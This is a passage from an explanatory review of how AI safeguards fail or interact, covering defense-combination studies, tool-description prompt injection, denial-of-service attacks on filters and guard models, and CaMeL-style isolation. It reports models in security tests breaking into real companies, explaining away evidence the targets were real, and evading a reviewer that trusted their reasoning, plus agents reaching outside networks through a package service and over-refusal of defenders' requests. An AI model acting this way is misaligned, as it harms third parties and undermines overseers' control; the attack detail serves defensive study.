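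Duddu and colleagues' method reached a balanced accuracy of 86% on 30 combinations of defenses that earlier work had not explored. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on combinations that conflict and combinations that don't. A simpler rule, that defenses are compatible exactly when they act at different stages, scored 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The method scored 90% on eight combinations from earlier papers, but the researchers had used earlier papers to design it, so the 86% is better evidence of how well it works.

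### Testing hundreds of combinations

Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Landseer*, tested combinations of techniques rather than predicting their effects. They began with 35 published techniques, but 11 had no public code and others no longer ran or didn't suit image data. They ended up with 11 working tools, which they combined in more than 700 ways on one small image classifier.

Eight of the 15 pairs discussed in earlier papers conflicted, meaning at least one performance measure got worse by more than a small threshold. Three of these conflicts contradicted earlier claims of compatibility. Two of those three pairs involved fingerprinting. The earlier claims about them came from the prediction method of Duddu and colleagues and from Szyller and Asokan, who had reported results for the fingerprinting but not for the other defense. Sharma and colleagues also point out that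 two techniques with the same purpose can behave differently, so a conflict between two particular tools doesn't mean every pair of that type will conflict.

The order of the defenses sometimes mattered, as it did with Maurer and Massey's ciphers. Removing unusual records before adding a watermark worked better than removing them afterwards when the developer also used a third defense, such as adversarial training, but the order made no difference without one. Duddu and colleagues check larger sets of defenses in pairs, which could miss an effect that appears only with three or more.

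Some of the other results are harder to believe. Adding a fingerprint to a set of five defenses greatly improved the model's resistance to altered inputs, even though fingerprinting doesn't change the model, according to Duddu and colleagues. Some of the measured interference may therefore be noise. Sharma and colleagues also report that defenses applied before or during training interfered with others in over 95% of combinations, but they count improvements as interference, so this is not a failure rate.

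Landseer assumes that combining defenses creates no new kinds of attack. It measures whether known protections get weaker or stronger, and it cannot detect a new way to fail that nobody has written a test for.

Nearly all of this evidence is about training image classifiers, and only part of it applies to the filters around a chatbot. A filter doesn't change the model, so it can't overwrite what the model learned, but it could remove something that another safeguard relies on. For example, a filter that tidies up incoming emails might remove the labels that another component added to mark them as untrusted.

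### A filter that may have helped attackers

*When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a conflict in a system closer to a deployed assistant. AI models choose tools by reading short descriptions of what each does, and an attacker who publishes or alters a tool can hide instructions in its description. The researchers tested eight models on 32 such attacks, with five runs of each. They counted an attack as successful only if it left physical evidence, such as a new file or a server log entry.

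Liu and colleagues then added a filter to two of the models. The attacks' success rate fell from 99.7% to 84.4% on GPT-4o but rose slightly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 98.0% to 99.8%. They suggest that the filter's instructions interfered with Gemini's own tendency to refuse. If so, removing the filter would remove the extra failures, which is what the strict test requires.

The evidence for this is weak. In 160 runs, the number used for each model in the main tests, a rise of 1.8 percentage points is about three extra successes, which could easily be luck. No whole number of successes in 160 runs comes to 99.8%, so it is unclear how Liu and colleagues arrived at that figure. They also didn't test their explanation, for instance by giving Gemini the filter's instructions without the filter. Since 98% of the attacks already worked on Gemini, the success rate could barely rise, and the test could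 hardly have shown a large harmful effect even if there was one.

The results show that the filter was a poor defense. It seems to have checked for openly malicious requests, but the hidden instructions presented harmful actions as routine steps the tool needed.

### False alarms as a weapon

Most research on filters is about harmful requests that get through. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, examined the opposite mistake, in which a filter blocks a harmless request. An attacker who can cause this reliably can stop someone from using an AI service, an attack called denial of service.

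Many programs add standard text to whatever the user types before sending it to the model. Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker who could slip about 30 innocent-looking characters into that text could make Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter, block more than 97% of harmless requests. The user would see only refusals, with no obvious reason. The refusals a model learns in training had a similar weakness. After further training on 20 corrupted examples, a ChatGPT model refused 78% of harmless requests.

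The blocked requests would have gone through without the filter, so this attack meets the strict test. But the attacker needs a lot of access. The strongest version requires the filter's internal parameters, which are public for Llama Guard, and a way to change files on the victim's computer or trick the victim into using altered ones. Someone with that much access could cause trouble without the filter, for example by making the program crash. Zhang and colleagues argue that false alarms are stealthier, which is probably true, but then the filter only adds a better option to those the attacker already had.

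Safeguards also refuse legitimate requests when nobody is attacking. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 12.2% of 2,390 requests from people defending computer systems in an authorised competition. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without them. Anthropic's newest filters, by comparison, refused 0.05% of ordinary users' requests. The defenders were refused far more often because their requests looked like an attacker's, so the safeguards left some of the people they should protect without help.

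### Making the guard take too long

A more recent attack needs much less access and targets AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools. Some developers have a second model check each action before the agent takes it. This guard reads the agent's task, the material it has collected and the action it proposes. The agent has to wait while the guard writes an analysis and then allows or blocks the action.

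In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that text in a web page or document could make the guard's output far longer than usual. Earlier attempts to prolong a model's output used irrelevant tasks, such as long puzzles. These lengthened a guard's output by at most 20%, because the guard inspected the puzzles without trying to solve them. Zhou and colleagues instead used text that resembled a safety analysis, which the guard continued as though it were part of its own analysis.

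The researchers developed the text on one freely available guard and then tried it on eight other models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Those models produced 13 to 63 times as much output as normal. In complete agent systems, the longest delays ranged from 18 times the usual wait, for an agent operating a desktop computer, to 148 times, for a group of agents that shared a guard. At 148 times, a two-second check would take almost five minutes. Agents that had never seen the attacker's text could also get stuck in the queue behind one that had.

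A time limit is an obvious fix, but the developer then has to decide what happens when the guard exceeds it. If the system blocks the action, the attacker has still stopped the agent from working, and if it allows the action, the attacker has got past the guard. Using a more capable model as the guard didn't reliably help, since some capable models followed the imitation more faithfully and took even longer. Filters placed in front of the guard missed the text because it was fluent and looked like ordinary safety analysis.

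This is the best example of a safeguard creating a new way for a deployed AI system to fail. The attacker only has to put text where an agent will read it to draw the guard model into a long analysis, and without the guard there would be no delay. Removing the guard would let through every attack it now stops, so the delay doesn't make it a bad idea. Fixed rules are faster and can't be delayed this way, but they miss attacks that depend on context, which is why developers started using models as guards.

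### Relying on a wall that wasn't there

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In these tests, the model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. The testers had switched off the filters that normally surround Anthropic's public models so they could measure what the models could do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls this safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Each model was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

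The damage varied. In one test, a fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of these systems leaked the passwords of the security company that owned it, and the model used them to get into the company's database. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it realized the target was real. The fourth incident, which Anthropic found later, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

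Removing the isolation would not have prevented any of this, since it was already missing. So the incidents fail the strict test if it is applied literally. The damage came from people's confidence in the isolation, which led them to do without the filters and to tell the models something false. Sagan's warning about guards who rely on their colleagues describes the same mistake. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, Anthropic admitted that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

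### How much Anthropic blamed the models

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had arguably been reasonable to treat real systems as simulated. It changed its mind after a longer investigation, and in September it also blamed the models for biased reasoning, because they explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and for recklessness, because they kept pursuing the task when this could cause harm.

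The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. The investigators showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to separate copies of it, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of these results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only about 1% of cases.

They also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model's output mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Yet the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet made it give up its original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

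If the false statement about internet access had been the whole cause, strong evidence against it should have changed what the model did. In an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it still took unauthorised actions. This also suggests that the false statement was not the whole cause, though Anthropic had not finished assessing the incident in September.

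Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained with exercises that rewarded the model for stopping when it met a legitimate obstacle. The company released the other version because employees found it more usable and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. It now thinks leaving them out was a mistake.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* puts more weight on the outside company that built all four tests, and calls the incidents a supply chain problem rather than four independent failures. A common supplier is a shared weakness, but the replays show that the models could have limited the damage by behaving differently, so the supplier's mistake doesn't excuse the models' behaviour.

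One of Anthropic's repairs is to have testers write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old sentence described another layer and became false when that layer failed, while the new instruction still applies if the connection is open. But the new wording won't be enough by itself. When the investigators reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since.

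### A monitor that trusted the model's account

Anthropic then checked whether its other safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied closely. The filters on its public models would have blocked all three. The safeguard that checks an agent's actions before they happen and the one that reviews records afterwards did less well.

| Model | Actions the advance check would have blocked | What the later review would have flagged |
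|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions, or about 50% with the model's reasoning hidden |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| Unreleased research model | 7% | The incident, but only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning |

The reviewer, itself an AI model, classed nearly all of the actions as permitted when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated. It flagged about half of them when the reasoning was hidden. Access to the reasoning made the safeguard much weaker, and hiding it would have prevented this failure.

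But hiding the reasoning everywhere would be a mistake, because the reviewer caught the research model only by reading what the model had written about the harm. Running the review twice, with and without the reasoning, would probably have caught both, but it would also have required more computing and produced more false alarms. The low figure for the advance check has a similar explanation. The check was instructed not to block the intended activities of a security exercise, and the research model's attack looked like one of those activities.

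### What the counts leave out

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It found six runs, from four incidents, in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one run in 23,500. That search missed some records, and a wider one covered roughly 481 million. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million of these, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents, now with seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe.

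Dividing by all 481 million records makes such failures look rarer than they are, because most of those records had nothing to do with breaking into computers. A better denominator would be the number of security tests that had an open connection by mistake, which Anthropic hasn't published. The search also looked specifically for signs of internet access, so it would not have found cases where people weakened one safeguard because they trusted another for a different reason. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to records from outside the period when they happened.

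There is even less evidence about filters and guards. Both denial-of-service studies measured attacks that the researchers designed themselves, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they happen. Landseer has the most systematic results, but they come from a single image classifier.

A before-and-after test can also hide the failures that a safeguard creates. Suppose 50 of 100 attacks work on an AI system with no filter. A new filter stops 20 of those 50 but makes five others work that used to fail. The total drops to 35, so the filter seems only to have helped. To find the five, testers would have to run every attack with and without the filter and publish the results for each attack, not just the totals.

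## How AI safeguards differ from encryption, and which repairs carry over

Email developers could repair much of the damage from Efail because they could state exactly what had gone wrong. AI developers often can't do this when a safeguard fails, which limits the repairs they can borrow from email. No published work appears to match the email repairs with AI safeguards, so the matches below are inferences.

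### A bound on forgery and a measured error rate

Cryptographers can calculate how likely an attacker is to defeat a sound integrity check. With a 128-bit tag, an attacker who alters a message and guesses the tag has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success. Even a trillion guesses would raise that chance to only about 3 in 10²⁷.

AI developers can only measure how often a filter fails against the attacks they have tried. Suppose it misses one attack in 1,000 and its mistakes are independent. An attacker who tries 1,000 different attacks gets at least one through with probability

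1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Her real chances may be better, because each refusal helps her adjust the next attempt, while a rejected tag does not. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites a study in which adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* that nobody can prove an AI model will correctly decide which actions to allow, because nobody has specified exactly which ones it should allow in every situation. Conventional security checks, by contrast, are predictable, either because they follow fixed rules or because breaking them would require solving a mathematical problem that experts believe to be very hard.

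This difference weakens any comparison between AI filters and the altered-ciphertext attack, which an enforced integrity check almost always stops. It matters less for comparisons with direct exfiltration, where the encryption met its security definition and the decrypted text still leaked.

### Why prompt injection isn't SQL injection

Security analogies can mislead, and SQL injection is a good example. SQL is a language for querying databases. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a query, an attacker can type a command and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains.

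Prompt injection may never have a complete fix, though programmers may expect the same kind of fix as for SQL injection because the two look alike. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called that comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). David C explains that a language model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data.

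The article instead recommends that developers limit the damage by using ordinary software to restrict what the system can do. A model reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

This explains why two of the email repairs have no counterpart inside current models, though it doesn't prove that no future model could keep instructions and data apart. One is closing tags, as Thunderbird does. HTML's grammar defines where a picture's address ends, so a program can close an unfinished one. No punctuation mark has that effect on a language model. Developers can mark outside text, and training can make a model more likely to follow the marks, but in Dongol's formal analysis this is secure only if the model does follow them.

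The integrity check has no counterpart either. It confirms that nobody has changed a message, and an assistant could check signatures on the emails it reads. But as Christodorescu and colleagues note, proof of a text's origin doesn't make the text safe or correct. A correctly signed email from a real supplier can still contain an injection, for instance if someone has broken into the supplier's account.

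### Who can make the repairs

An AI company that runs the filters, the model and the display can change them all together, which gives it a clear advantage over email developers. Email programs have many makers, and Schwenk and colleagues found no uniform defense against direct exfiltration among them. Microsoft, by contrast, could fix EchoLeak on its own servers.

AI systems have no equivalent of the old S/MIME messages that stay vulnerable for as long as someone keeps a copy. The nearest thing is an assistant's long-term memory. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which an injected instruction got into the stored memories, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker through image requests. Blocking those requests would stop the leak but leave the instruction in memory.

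The advantage shrinks when an assistant loads add-ons from other companies or works with their agents. The parts then have many owners again, and perhaps nobody is responsible for how they fit together.

### How CaMeL keeps a stranger's text out of the plan

The most important repair for direct exfiltration was to isolate parts that came from different sources. A language model can't do this internally, so researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built a system called CaMeL (2025) that does it outside the model. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how the system works and how it builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models.

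Take again the woman who wants the delivery date from a supplier's email in her calendar.

1. A planning model receives her request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the date and adds it to the calendar.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the email under a name that the program can use, but the planning model never receives the text.
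3. A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns the date. It has no tools, and the program specifies that its answer must be a date.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels. The researchers call these labels capabilities.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

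If the email contains a command to forward her mailbox, the command reaches only the quarantined model, which can't forward anything. The planning model chose the actions before any component opened the email. But a false date in the email would still go into her calendar.

A false value can do more damage when the program uses it as a recipient's address, which is why CaMeL labels values with their source. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes may get the quarantined model to return her own address instead of Bob's. The program would then run exactly as written and send her the document. Willison's original design had this gap. In CaMeL, the label shows that the address came from the notes, so the policy can require the user's approval before the document is sent.

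Schneier (2025) wrote in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* that CaMeL "seems like an important advance". He had attributed Efail to sound components interacting badly, and CaMeL controls an interaction without trying to perfect the model.

### What CaMeL scored and what it costs

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, which researchers run with and without injections hidden in the material the assistant reads. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared defenses for an assistant built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. For CaMeL, they used the published results, which they couldn't fully reproduce.

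| Defense | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Marking outside text | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Model that cleans tool results | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but its completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by 29 percentage points. Reported completion rates vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives 67% on AgentDojo, and *ConfGuard* (2026) gives 77%. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL against a rival system. That version completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, though again none of 629 attacks succeeded.

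The zero in the table is weak evidence for CaMeL, because a much simpler defense also scored zero. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who built the simpler defense, concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. CaMeL's design is a better argument for it, because the planning model doesn't receive the injection, however an attacker words it, while a model that cleans text might miss a new wording.

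Most of the lost usefulness comes from planning in advance. If the supplier's email says the date is in an attachment, an ordinary assistant can open the attachment, but CaMeL can do so only if the plan allowed for it. CaMeL also handles requests such as "do what this email asks" poorly, because the necessary actions are in the untrusted text. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, add that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. The CaMeL researchers warn that users who get too many approval requests may say yes to everything.

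CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so it wouldn't by itself have stopped an attack like SearchLeak, where a link put the attacker's words into the search box. Tallam and Miller also point out that information can leak through indirect signals. For example, if a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, whoever runs the page can learn the number by counting the visits.

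### When CaMeL agents work together

In follow-up research, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) examined whether CaMeL's guarantee holds when several agents cooperate. They built a system of three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate the work, one to query a database and one to send messages. They planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address, then asked the system to send a colleague called Julie a summary of job applicants by chat.

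The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinator put the summary inside its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user. That agent's planning model therefore read the injection and added an email to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another.

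The coordinator passed on text without marking which part was untrusted, much as the mail gateways that Efail exposed passed on decrypted text without marking which part was secret. The coordinator's failure is the clearest AI example of an unsound system built from sound parts, since each agent met CaMeL's standard for keeping untrusted text out of its plan. However, the researchers had switched off the data policies, and a rule about who may receive applicants' details might have blocked the email.

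They also proved that the problem is hard to avoid. If one agent can read untrusted material and then write a request to another agent based on it, the second agent's plan depends on that material. Any system of two or more agents that can freely chain their tools allows this.

The repair, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries the instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries the data with its labels. The receiving agent's planning model can refer to this data but not read it.

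The evaluation of multi-CaMeL used five models and a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases for each model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the success rate varied widely between models. It was 36.1% for GPT-4.1, 1.5% for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5.

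The benchmark therefore leaves almost no room for CaMeL to help those two stronger models. On a separate set of industrial tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered their completion rate by 13.4 points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by less than one point more. The stronger models aren't immune, since Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large competition in which attackers had some success against every leading model they tried. So a developer who adopts CaMeL today accepts a lower completion rate mostly for protection against attacks that this benchmark doesn't contain.

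### CaMeL outside simple office tasks

Agents that operate a computer by viewing the screen and clicking are harder to isolate, because they normally look at the screen before every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a program in advance, with branches for every situation it could anticipate. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

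It also remained vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An advertisement can imitate a cookie notice so that the agent clicks on it and follows a branch that was already in the plan. Policies offer little protection against this because a click can do anything from closing a notice to deleting a file.

Simplified versions of CaMeL may lose its benefits. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that a CaMeL-style check on agents that type commands into a computer brought no measurable reduction in attacks, though the check adapted only one of CaMeL's principles. CaMeL's own policies apply to only one tool call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules about a whole run, which could, for example, require an agent to eventually confirm or cancel every booking it starts.

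Google uses a related idea in its Chrome browser, where a separate model checks each action that the browsing agent proposes. Google Cloud says that the design was partly inspired by CaMeL and that the checker receives only a description of the action. Google also restricts the agent to websites relevant to the task. This restriction is fixed once someone has chosen the sites, but the checker is still a model and can make mistakes.

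### Failing closed before the injection can act

An AI agent has no reliable check for injections, so it can't fail closed in quite the way an email program does. But it can give up its dangerous tools whenever it might have read an injection. Dongol gave a machine-checked proof of when this is enough.

The proof compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if injections never let an attacker tell apart two possible values of the user's data that she couldn't tell apart using the imaginary agent. Suppose a user wants his assistant to send his calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that makes it send the calendar reveals nothing that a genuine request wouldn't, but one that also makes it send a password-reset code gives the attacker information that a meeting request wouldn't.

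Dongol proved that an agent is secure in this sense if, at the moment it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool an injection could use. If the agent reads the email and loses its sending tool one step later, the injection can act in between.

The theorem covers agents with a fixed plan and injections that each trigger a single tool call, and it assumes the attacker can't time the agent's steps. It doesn't measure usefulness. An agent that refuses everything is perfectly secure, and an agent without its sending tool can't answer the email it has just read. Dongol also found that an agent with CaMeL-style labels could leak if an attacker saw the requests it had refused, for example in an error message, so developers have to hide refused requests as well as block them.

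Filters on a model's answers can also fail closed, but false alarms are then a bigger problem than in email. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's newest filters, a service with ten million requests a day would block about 5,000, most of them presumably harmless.

### Passing status from one layer to the next

GnuPG's fixed status lines left out a warning, so Enigmail had to search the program's printed English for it. AI services can easily avoid that mistake. Microsoft tells developers who use its hosted models to read a field that records whether the filter stopped an answer, and to check separately for an error in the filter's result. A program that skipped the second check might treat an answer as clean when the filter hadn't worked.

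Keeping track of where a text came from is harder in AI systems. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that when a model combines several sources, developers currently have to assume that the output depends on all of them. A summary of a private file and a stranger's email is then labelled both private and untrusted, and after a few more steps almost everything carries every label. CaMeL reduces the problem by tracking separate values outside the model. But Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that its interpreter can leave a value labelled as trusted when an untrusted condition determined it.

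### Removing old permissions

New messages were at risk as long as programs still accepted old encryption methods. In an AI system, a forgotten permission can do similar damage. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran "ping" without asking. Ping looks up another computer's name, then tests whether that computer is reachable. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how an injection could put secret keys into the name, so that the lookup would send them to the attacker.

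A company can remove such a permission from a hosted service more easily than email developers could drop an old format, because users have no archive that they need the old permission to open. It can't do this for models that people have downloaded, because it can publish a safer version but can't withdraw existing copies.

### Testing the whole assembly

The Efail researchers found the leaks by testing complete email programs, a method that carries over well to AI safeguards. Microsoft advises customers to test its filters in their own applications. Dongol's definition suggests a specific test, in which a tester runs the agent twice with the same malicious email but a different secret each time, then compares what an outsider could observe. The injection has caused a leak if the observations differ but would have been the same had the agent ignored the injection.

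Such a test has to include services that nobody thinks of as part of the AI system. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had restricted the agents' network access, but they could use a shared software-package service that made outside requests on their behalf. Testing only the agents' direct connections would have missed this route.

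Results are less conclusive for AI systems than they were for email, because a model may ignore an injection in one run and follow it in the next. No attack on multi-CaMeL succeeded in 949 cases per model, but even that result is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, or about one attack in 250.
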